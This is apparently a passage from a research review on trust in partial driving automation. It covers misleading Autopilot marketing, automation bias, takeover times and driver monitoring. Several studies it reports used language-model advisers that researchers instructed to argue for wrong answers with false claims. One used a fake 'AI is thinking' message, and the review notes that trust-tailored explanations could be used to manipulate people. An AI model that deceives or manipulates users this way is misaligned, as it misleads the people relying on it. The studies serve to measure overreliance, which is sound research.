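The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, raised the same concern at a March 2026 hearing on two fatal crashes, which a later section covers. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to children in the back, WDBO reported. She argued that carmakers market these systems as safety improvements that let drivers turn their attention elsewhere. The vice chair, Michael Graham, said that some systems have trouble detecting stationary objects and that makers disclose this only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read from cover to cover.

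Ford and other makers reply that partial automation is not designed to replace the driver, who must be ready to take control at any time. That accurately describes a Level 2 driver's duty, but a commercial can leave an impression that no later statement removes, and an accurate statement helps only those who see it. Tesla also states in its manual that Autopilot's steering is a "hands-on feature". The IIHS president, David Harkey, told Insurance Journal (2019) that this message "clearly hasn't reached everybody", given that almost half of the people surveyed thought otherwise. The makers' reply also doesn't answer Graham's complaint. A driver who knows only that they must always be ready doesn't know that they are likely to have to take over when the car approaches a stopped vehicle.

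### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. The DMV objected to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's description of a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published these words in 2021 and still couldn't when the DMV decided the case, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

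An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV adopted the judge's finding that both terms were misleading and unlawful, but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would apply. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

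Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge ruled that the naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". In doing so, the judge attributed intent to the company, which goes further than finding that the names were untrue.

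On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would keep its licences. The advertising in question had begun nearly five years earlier. People who bought their cars in that time do not forget the name when Tesla stops advertising with it, and many of them will have driven thousands of kilometres without a failure that would correct what the name suggested.

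Drivers also learn little about the car's limits from the new wording, since "Supervised" describes the driver's job. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* gives a plainer description of Autopilot, taken from Tesla's website, which says that it matches the speed of traffic and helps to steer within a marked lane. A driver could learn more from that description than from either name, but would still have to guess what the car does when traffic is standing still. Teoh similarly says that a name alone cannot teach anyone how to use a system.

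### Telling drivers when the system fails

Honest information about a system should lower the trust of a driver who expected a faultless car and raise the trust of one who expected a poor one. Knocton and colleagues found that people trusted a mine-detection aid more once they knew its false-alarm rate. In the Ulm study, information about malfunctions hardly changed initial trust, but in the experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, stressing takeovers reduced it. A maker that doesn't mention a system's limits for fear of putting buyers off may be giving up safety without gaining any sales.

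Information about a system's failures is more likely to help a driver decide when to look if it is specific. In the earlier cost model, a driver who knows only that the car fails at one vehicle in 1,000 has no reason to check, since 1,000 checks cost 5,000 and prevent an expected loss of 900. Suppose the driver also knows that the failures involve stationary vehicles, and the traffic ahead looks as if it might be stationary on ten of the 1,000 approaches, including the one where it is. Checking on only those ten costs 50 and prevents the same expected loss.

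An accurate failure rate on its own could therefore do harm, because it gives drivers a sound reason to stop watching the road. A description of when the car fails can help them look at the right moment, but only if they remember it months later and are watching closely enough to recognise the situation. Drivers who learn that the system has trouble with stationary vehicles may also conclude that they can relax everywhere else, and no carmaker can list every condition in which its system will fail. The warning about stationary vehicles has to supplement the general duty to watch the road, and a carmaker would have to put it somewhere more prominent than the owner's manual.

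## Assistants that give false information or advice

Many driving assistants speak during the drive. They give a reason for slowing down, recommend a route or answer questions, and some of what they tell the driver is false.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated assistant's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as leaving the motorway because the navigation system wrongly reports a closure. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the assistant gave no prompt, such as keeping up speed towards a queue because no warning has sounded. These errors are harmful cases of what research on warnings calls compliance and reliance, respectively. People also miss queues without an assistant, so a mistake is evidence of automation bias only if the same people would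 have made it less often alone or with better advice.

### False statements from an agent in the car

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested how false information affects drivers of a Level 3 car. Thirty people, aged 25 on average, each completed two simulated drives of about seven minutes. A small humanoid robot in the car told them about events such as fog, a tunnel or roadworks, and asked them to take over at some of these. Half of the drivers heard only true information, while for the other half, one of the three pieces of information about an event was false.

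The researchers also varied how much the robot explained. In the first drive, it described what was happening or what the driver should do and immediately gave the reason. In the second, it gave only the description unless drivers asked for more, and nine of the 30 never asked.

Drivers who heard false information about an event took over 2.45 seconds after a justified request, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. A car at 120 km/h travels about 30 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these drivers were slower because they looked at the road for confirmation before acting.

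The slower takeovers suggest that drivers doubted the robot's messages more than they doubted the automated driving. If they had lost faith in the whole car, including its automated driving, they might have taken the wheel sooner. However, overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, though with 15 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Drivers also seem to have missed or forgiven some of the false statements. Those who heard false information rated the system's accuracy at 4.87 on a scale from 1 to 7, above the midpoint, compared with 5.73 in the other group.

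In the drive without automatic explanations, drivers who had heard false information obeyed fewer takeover requests than the other drivers. In the drive with explanations, the two groups did not differ significantly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the explanations kept trust in the unreliable robot too high. That is possible, but the drive without explanations always came second, when the misinformed drivers had already heard false statements for a whole drive. The result also depends on very few cases, because drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests. Refusing was harmless, because the car then avoided the obstacle by itself.

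Carmakers have begun to replace scripted voices with language models, which can hold a conversation. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe et al., 2025) compared a ChatGPT-based agent with a scripted agent and with no agent. Forty people drove a simulated car with no automation through hazards such as a child running into the road and a car cutting in. After each hazard, both agents gave the same sympathetic comment, but only the ChatGPT-based one could continue the conversation. Drivers kept a steadier speed and lane position with the ChatGPT-based agent than with the scripted agent or no agent. They also rated it more competent than the scripted agent and reported more trust based on feeling.

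Bond and colleagues showed that a pleasant conversation can raise trust in an agent without any test of whether its answers are true. They did not vary the accuracy of the agent's answers, so their experiment can't show whether drivers would notice a false one.

Neither experiment varied the truthfulness of the assistant's information while the driver and the car steered together. In Taylor's study the driver and the car took turns driving, and in Bond's the driver did all the driving. Taylor's study is closer to shared steering, but false information may affect drivers differently when they can feel the assistant's steering through the wheel.

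### Advice that is wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn to discount an assistant that keeps giving wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half of the questions right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text chat, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

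The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on this last question.

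| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answer after each question? | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: language model | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: language model | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: language model | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
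| 4: another participant | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the participant had been very unsure about. With feedback, people followed the adviser that had always been right more often than the one that had always been wrong. Still, 61% followed the one that had always been wrong, although only about 40% would have changed their answers by chance. They also gave it only 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

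The third experiment made persuasion harder. Its 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, and the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser argued for a wrong answer to this question, so every student it persuaded gave up a right one. With feedback, the adviser persuaded 67% of students if it had been helpful and 21% if it had been unhelpful. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, respectively.

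Jones and colleagues treat the last two figures as equal because the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 10 percentage points in favour of the helpful adviser to 30 points in favour of the unhelpful one. The helpful adviser could therefore still have a small advantage, but not one as large as the 46 points seen with feedback.

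Feedback made people less likely to follow a bad adviser, but more likely to follow a good one that had just become wrong. They gave up a correct answer 67% of the time after seeing proof that the adviser's four previous answers were right, compared with 38% without that proof. Switching may still have been sensible, given what they knew. The ideal learner described earlier would estimate an adviser's reliability at 5/6 (83%) after four right answers and 1/6 (17%) after four wrong ones. Participants had also learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, so they had reason to think they were right only about half the time. A driver who trusts a car after a thousand correct responses is in a similar position when it makes its first mistake.

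In the same experiment, some participants saw only one line that named an answer as correct, with no supporting argument. Overall, 17% adopted the wrong answer after seeing this line, compared with 42% after a conversation. A voice agent that can answer objections may therefore mislead drivers more than a false dashboard message. But the gap could be smaller in a car, where a driver has little time to argue and may assume a dashboard message comes from a sensor.

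### Language models and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online got advice from either a language model or another participant, always with feedback. Over all five questions, they chose the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was a language model and 65% when it was another participant, including when the adviser agreed with them from the start. On the first question, before the adviser had a track record, the gap was wider among people whose adviser disagreed with them, at 83% for the language model and 50% for the other participant.

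This does not show that people prefer a machine to a human expert, because the human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions. They had to argue for an answer that the researchers assigned at random, which differed from their own original answer about half the time. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the language model's. A driving instructor in the passenger seat would be more persuasive than these advisers.

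The high figure for the first question suggests that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build gradually. After four correct answers, the language model's success rate was 90%, not significantly higher than at the start. After two right and two wrong answers, it was 55%.

Participants had trouble judging why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose adviser was always wrong attributed its false statements to error (5.7 out of 7) about as strongly as to instructions to mislead (5.9). The cause affects when an assistant needs checking. If it makes mistakes, people need to check it on hard problems, but if it steers them towards somebody else's interests, they need to check it wherever those interests are at stake, even on easy questions.

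The students were not paid for correct answers, and the conversations took place within a single session. The adviser also argued equally hard for whatever answer it was given, right or wrong. An assistant that makes unintentional errors might show more signs of doubt, or it might be more convincing because its errors are closer to the truth.

### Why feedback makes the difference

People can sometimes judge an adviser without being told the right answers, by noticing how often it agrees with them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability p, the assistant is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. They then agree in this share of cases:

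p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − r)

A person who is right 95% of the time will agree with a perfect assistant in 95% of cases and with one that is always wrong in 5%, so they can easily tell the two apart without any feedback. But a person who is right half the time will agree with any assistant in half of cases, however accurate it is, and cannot tell from a disagreement which of them is wrong.

The experiments reproduced this second case. Participants had been right about two of the first four questions and received no feedback. The adviser agreed with them on two of the four, whether it was always right or always wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that this equal agreement may have removed a cue that people used successfully in earlier studies of advice. The result is therefore close to a worst case, but a realistic one, because people often ask an assistant about things they don't know.

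Participants could still partly tell from the arguments whether the adviser was right. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted several false answers were no more suspicious on the last question. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough, without outside confirmation, to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

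Being confident of a correct answer gives some protection against false ones. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, participants who had been 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one from the language model, compared with about one point for those who had been 50% confident. An assistant's falsehoods are therefore most persuasive to people who are unsure, who also have the most reason to ask. But participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

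### When a driver would find out

Drivers get some kinds of feedback faster than people using a chat assistant. If a driving assistant reports that the lane ahead is clear and a truck is standing in it, a driver who looks up will see the error immediately. The probability p that the driver is right about what is in plain view is close to 1, so a few disagreements are enough to expose a bad assistant. This protection depends on the driver looking at the road, and a driver who has the assistant describe it may look less.

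Other errors may stay hidden for years. If an agent wrongly tells a driver that the car brakes for stationary vehicles, the driver may not find out until a crash. A false claim from the manufacturer carries the same risk.

Drivers never discover some errors because they follow the advice. A driver who detours around a nonexistent road closure does not see that the road is open. If the agent recommends the slower of two routes, the driver learns how long that route took but not how long the other would have taken. Even a late arrival can be hard to attribute to the advice, since traffic that nobody could have predicted may have caused it.

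Results from the chat experiments therefore apply best to an agent's claims about things the driver can't see, especially the car's own limits, and least to claims about the road in front of an attentive driver. But the ratings in Taylor's study suggest that drivers miss some false statements even when they can check the robot's descriptions against the screen.

A car could supply some of the missing feedback by listing, after a drive, the times the agent's information turned out to be wrong, such as a reported closure that other cars drove through. The list would include only errors that the car or its maker later detected, so it could make the agent look more reliable than it is.

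### A recommendation that left something out

Advice can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose an alternative airport when they could not land as planned. The pilots used a flight simulator and a tablet that listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. Eight pilots had only this list. The other 24 also saw coloured marks that highlighted possible problems, and were split into three equal groups. For the first group, the system appeared only in an emergency and recommended up to three airports. The second group had the system throughout the flight, so that they could plan ahead, but got no recommendations. The third group had this continuous support and also got recommendations in an emergency.

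In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land there. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, which is close by and looked suitable on every criterion in the table. But the other aircraft bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and Hanover was filling up. The system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what the table showed, and any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

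One of the eight pilots with only the list chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six of the eight with recommendations alone, four of those with continuous support alone, and three of those with both. Pilots who saw the recommendation and chose Hanover showed both forms of automation bias. They acted on bad advice, and they did not ask about traffic because nothing on the screen prompted them to.

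The groups are too small for firm conclusions. Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the pilots without AI support, and chance would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 2% of the time. The data can't show whether continuous support was safer than recommendations. There was also only one scenario of this kind, and pilots who asked learned that the airline's preferred airports included Hanover.

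The pilots' comments as they worked support the numbers. Three pilots in the group that received only recommendations set them aside to think for themselves, and two of these three were the only ones in the group who thought of traffic. The coloured marks also distracted pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and other airports in red. Many pilots considered these runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, and some looked for airports without red marks.

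Pilots were under no time pressure in this scenario and took about equally long with every version of the system, so lack of time does not explain the mistake. In another scenario, an engine failed and the recommended airport was a good one. Pilots with AI support then decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those without it. The same system can therefore save time when its advice is good, but it can also narrow pilots' search when the advice leaves something out.

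A driver could face the same problem if an agent recommended a route for its travel time without considering ice on the road. The route may be the fastest, and the driver is misled only by assuming that the recommendation covers everything that matters. A reminder of what the system leaves out might help, but the pilots had received one before they started. A question at the moment of decision, such as "Have you checked the weather?", might work better, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

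### Showing confidence and giving reasons

One remedy is for the assistant to show how confident it is, so that people know which answers to check. A review of earlier research by Zhang and colleagues found that this had repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on AI advice. It helps only if the confidence is accurate, because showing high confidence in a wrong answer directs attention away from the error. The ship-steering and quiz experiments described earlier showed that people gain little from confidence figures that poorly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

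An overconfident assistant can look well informed and still deserve much less trust than its figures suggest. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, created one for their experiments by making it right less often than its displayed confidence implied. From their formula, if it displays confidence c, its average chance of being right is

(0.5 + 2c) / 3

When the assistant displays 95% confidence, it is right only 80% of the time. Someone who checks only answers below 90% would not check these answers, one in five of which is wrong. People can learn to discount the displayed confidence, but only if they find out which answers were right.

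In the research that Zhang and colleagues review, explanations often led people, even experts, to accept advice blindly, although an explanation lets a person inspect the reasons as well as the conclusion. An explanation makes even a wrong answer look considered. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment on automated target recognition in which giving people more information produced the best performance when the aid was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable.

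The chat experiments suggest one reason why. The language models' arguments contained false statements in 94% of conversations when the answer they supported was wrong, compared with 7% when it was right. People who were unsure of the answer usually accepted the arguments for wrong answers despite these errors. An explanation lets a person check advice only if it includes something the person can verify. A driver who looks up can check "Slowing for the queue behind the white van" but not "Slowing because of an increased risk ahead."

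Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by hiding it until they have made their own choice or by adding a delay. According to Zhang and colleagues, this reduces overreliance, but people dislike it. Some pilots in their study nevertheless suggested it themselves. One compared it to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer will give an independent opinion.

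### Matching explanations to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried giving explanations only when a person's trust was very low or very high. In their experiments, members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and answered again. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments, the assistant was a simulation that answered correctly about two-thirds of the time.

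Trust affected how people used the next piece of advice. When a doctor's diagnosis differed from the assistant's, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher. The correlations between trust and acceptance were about 0.8 to 0.95, far higher than in the ship-steering study, but they compare average behaviour at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between people and cases.

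The assistant added reasons in favour of its answer if trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong if trust was above 8. Inappropriate reliance was the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of correct advice that they rejected, counting only cases where the person and the assistant initially disagreed.

When trust was low, supporting reasons reduced this total by 9–38%, depending on the task and the assistant. The often-quoted 38% is the best of these results. When trust was high, opposing reasons reduced the total by 19–36% and overreliance alone by 10–23%. Final answers became more accurate in both situations. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting reasons made doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

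People who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, and this delay may have contributed to the benefit. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers tried a 10-second message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work, and this did not help. The message was also a small falsehood about the assistant's abilities, and if it had worked, it would have raised trust for no good reason.

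The method had similar benefits with a real language model, Llama 3.1, in a test with 30 people per group. When trust was below 5 or above 8, people gave correct final answers 67.8% of the time with adapted explanations and 58.4% without them.

The method would be difficult to use outside a laboratory because it needs a new trust rating after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to estimate trust from the history of right and wrong answers. The best of their five estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none identified moments of very high or low trust well. People in the experiments also learned the correct answer after every case. Without that feedback, trust might reflect only how persuasive the assistant had been, and a system that responded to that trust could strengthen a false belief.

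The method also responds to how much a person trusts the assistant, not to whether that trust is justified. A user may have good reason to trust a system highly, while a user with moderate trust gets no extra help even when the assistant is about to be wrong. Choosing reasons according to what a person already believes makes the assistant less truthful, because a doubtful user sees only the case for the advice, even if the case against it is stronger. The researchers warn that others could use the same technique to manipulate people.

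In a car, these remedies suit advice that the driver can consider before acting. A driver deciding whether to use a Level 2 system in heavy rain can spend 15 seconds considering reasons against it before setting off. A car at 120 km/h travels 500 metres in 15 seconds, so an explanation that long would come too late for a driver approaching a stopped truck.

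## Attention while supervising, taking over, and driver monitoring

When a Level 2 system fails at speed, the driver has a few seconds to notice and correct the error, perhaps after weeks with nothing to correct. Good performance makes this harder. The car steers well, so the driver glances at a phone and nothing happens. Later glances last longer, and during each one the driver loses track of what is on the road. If the car then fails to slow for a stopped truck, the driver has to look up, notice that the car isn't braking, work out what is ahead, choose between braking and swerving, and act.

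Complacency means checking an assistant less than its errors warrant because it has worked well so far. Drivers may simply be responding to experience if each check seems to take more effort than it is worth, although the word implies that they are at fault. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people become less able to take over a task when they are not doing it. They lose situation awareness (knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next) within seconds or minutes, and their skills fade over months or years.

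### Ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described these problems in industrial process plants long before cars could steer themselves. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and both are easiest for someone who is already in control.

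Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

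Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to start, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant immediately knows far less, has had less practice, and probably faces an unusual problem. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary. She argued that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

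A car closing on a stopped truck is one of these fast failures, but drivers have some advantages over plant operators. They can see the hazard through the windscreen rather than inferring it from dials, and braking is simple and familiar. A busy road also offers more to look at than a steady instrument panel, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly. But Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person, and a car buyer may get no training.

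### Easier driving, harder failures

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation makes routine work easier but failures harder to handle. Earlier driving research supports both claims, according to the review in de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*. In two simulator studies by Young and Stanton, drivers rated their workload at 57% of the maximum when driving manually, 44% with adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead), and 12% when the car also steered. In a study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed just before a curve while drivers were doing a task on an in-car display, and every driver left the road.

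In most of these studies, a rare failure surprised drivers, often only once per session. De Winter and colleagues instead made drivers intervene about once every three minutes. In their first experiment, 24 people drove through a simulated town in four sessions of about 12 minutes. They drove manually in one session and left both steering and speed to the car in another. In the other two, the car helped only at junctions, controlling just the steering in one session and both steering and speed in the other.

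In each session where the car controlled speed, the automation failed at two red lights. The car slowed to 11 km/h, then the automation switched off without warning 12 to 20 metres before the junction, and the car crossed on red unless the driver braked. Eight of the 24 drivers ran at least one of these lights in the fully automated session, and ten did in the session where the car drove only at junctions. Four drivers ran a red light in the manual session, although they had several times as many opportunities to do so.

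The same drivers coped much better with a pedestrian who walked into the road after the automation had silently switched off. In the fully automated session, they braked on average 3.83 seconds after the pedestrian started walking, compared with 3.74 seconds in the manual session. Nobody hit the pedestrian in either session. These times are long because the pedestrian took several seconds to reach the road.

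The second experiment, with 27 other people, gave a similar result. When the car in front braked hard, drivers braked after 1.01 seconds in the fully automated session, compared with 1.53 seconds in manual driving. They had less reason to hurry when driving manually, since they were following at 40 metres on average rather than 21. There were five collisions, all in the session where the car controlled only speed. A five-to-none split between that session and the fully automated one would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

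More automation therefore didn't make every failure harder to handle. Drivers responded quickly to visible events such as a pedestrian or a braking car, but often overlooked a car that slowed for a light and then failed to stop. They were also unusually well prepared because they knew failures would come. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and the drivers' extra task, pressing a button when a diamond changed into a triangle, kept their eyes on the same screen as the road. A driver reading a phone after many trouble-free trips has none of these advantages.

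Frequent failures kept drivers alert but also annoyed them. Automation reduced physical demand and effort, and drivers responded faster to the triangles, a sign of spare attention. But in the first experiment, drivers found automation that controlled speed more frustrating than manual driving. In the second, 12 of the 27 drivers said adaptive cruise control made them feel stressed or uneasy. Designers can't solve the attention problem by adding failures, which Bainbridge warned would make operators stop trusting the system.

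### Four weeks in the same car

Field studies show how drivers behave when failures are rare and unscheduled. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent drivers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel, and recorded them on camera for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports early results from the study. Over the month, the chance that a driver using the system would seem disengaged more than doubled. By then, drivers were also over 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as when they steered for themselves.

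*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 29 drivers in three groups. It counted visual-manual tasks, such as handling a phone, eating or using the centre screen, while driving on motorways at over 25 mph. All three groups did more of these tasks with Pilot Assist than without it. In two groups, distraction with the system on increased from the first two weeks to the last two. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on from the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

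Hands-off driving was rare despite the large increase. Drivers in the three groups had both hands off the wheel for at most 0.7% of motorway driving time, manual and assisted combined. They spent far more time on phones and food.

Three changes could help explain the third group's distraction. Software updates had made the automated steering more continuous, the researchers had recruited people who drove more on motorways, and the training had changed. The first two groups heard mainly about the system's limits, while the third heard about its benefits. An effect of training would fit the earlier experiments, in which a driver's introduction to a system affected how much they watched the road, but the Volvo study can't separate it from the effects of the other changes.

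Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to answer a message may turn on Pilot Assist first, but might have answered it anyway in a car without the system. In that case, some of the distraction seen with the system on would have happened without it, and the system may even make that distraction less dangerous. Still, the increase over the month in two of the groups suggests that drivers were also adapting to the system.

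### Taking over on request

A Level 3 car that recognises its limits can tell the driver when to take over. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues tested this with 20 drivers who answered trivia questions on a tablet during two half-hour simulated drives. They also reviewed earlier measurements. The table gives average times from a takeover request to the driver's response.

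| Kind of request | Response time |
|---|---|
| Urgent, on a test track, with a hazard ahead | 2.1 seconds |
| Urgent, on a test track, without a hazard | 2.3 seconds |
| With 5 or 10 seconds' notice, in the simulator | 4.1 seconds |
| In stages, starting with a mild message, on a test track | 17 seconds |
| With 30 seconds' notice of a motorway exit, in the simulator | about 22 seconds for the largest group |

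Drivers who had more time to take over used it, so a response after 22 seconds doesn't mean they needed 22 seconds. The extra time can still be valuable. In an earlier experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers could take over within a couple of seconds whether they had five or seven seconds before an obstacle, but with five they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots.

After drivers take over by pressing the brake or a button, their gaze and steering take time to return to normal. Schwarz and colleagues also measured these delays, and found that gaze often took 20 seconds or more to recover and steering up to 30. They conclude that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking control. An earlier study by Merat and colleagues found similar delays, with drivers taking around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise it fully.

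The 20-second figure for gaze probably exaggerates the delay. The researchers calculated the share of time a driver looked at the road ahead over a moving window of 17 seconds, and estimated when it would reach 70%. Suppose a driver looks ahead 10% of the time before the takeover and 80% from the moment it begins. If the window covers the previous 17 seconds, the measured share after t seconds is

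0.1 + 0.7·t/17

It reaches 0.7 only after about 15 seconds, although the driver's gaze changed at once. The steering result does not have this problem, but it is based on greater variation across drivers and events during the first 30 seconds, which is weak evidence of how long any one driver took to recover. Drivers probably do need more time to regain full control than to touch the pedal, but how much more is uncertain.

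### Failures without a request

In a silent failure, the driver gets no request to take over, either because the automation has switched itself off without a clear signal or because it is still on but has failed to detect a hazard. A better display can help with the first kind, because the car can detect that its own state has changed. De Winter and colleagues point out that a display can't warn the driver about a truck that the sensors have missed. Schwarz and colleagues did not test missing requests, but called them a particularly concerning failure.

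In Mishler's simulator study, nearly all drivers who got a takeover request avoided a crash, while most of those who got none crashed. Both groups were already holding the wheel, so the request mainly helped drivers notice the problem and decide to act.

Even a driver who is watching the road can lose time in a silent failure by waiting to see whether the car will brake. If a car travelling at 120 km/h normally starts to brake four seconds from a stationary vehicle, a driver who waits until that point has little time to react. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 79 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.4 seconds at 120 km/h. That leaves the driver 1.6 seconds to notice that the car hasn't braked and press the pedal hard. In a review that de Winter and colleagues cite, average braking times ranged from 0.7 seconds for fully expected events to 1.5 seconds when an object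 suddenly entered the road. In a study by Young and Stanton, drivers took 3.5 seconds to respond to an unexpected automation failure, and a driver who took that long in this example would hit the vehicle.

Braking before the car normally would is safer, but a driver who always does so gains little from the automation. Bainbridge advised designers to make automatic systems fail obviously. She noted that automatic control can instead hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. For example, a lane-keeping system might steer steadily against a strong crosswind and then disengage just when the driver most needs to know how much correction the car requires.

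### Sensors, timers and alerts

A driver monitoring system is meant to restore the driver's attention before a failure occurs. The simplest kind uses a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a set time, the car reminds the driver, and the alerts become more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. A slight turn of the wheel resets the timer.

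Turning force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention. A driver who is watching carefully but holding the wheel still on a straight road may get a reminder, which is a false alarm. The sensor can also miss a driver who is reading a phone with a heavy hand resting on the wheel.

A second study by IIHS and the same university followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only with a torque sensor. Its warnings began with an icon, a flashing blue light and a written message, followed by more visual and audible alerts. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

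The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They had at least one hand on the wheel during around half of the warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, most often by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers also spent a larger share of the time around each alert looking away, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner after an alert ended. They reliably did what was needed to stop the alerts, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without reading the numbers. The study had no comparison group without alerts, so it can't show whether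 drivers would have paid even less attention without them.

Frequent short lapses could be safer than rare long ones. Suppose that in every 30 seconds, one driver looks away once for six seconds and another looks away three times for two seconds each. Both look away 20% of the time. If a hazard appears at a random moment, the first driver has a 13% chance of taking more than two seconds to look up, while the second always looks up within two seconds. But if drivers need several seconds after looking up to understand the road again, the second driver may never fully do so between glances away. IIHS similarly says that lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value.

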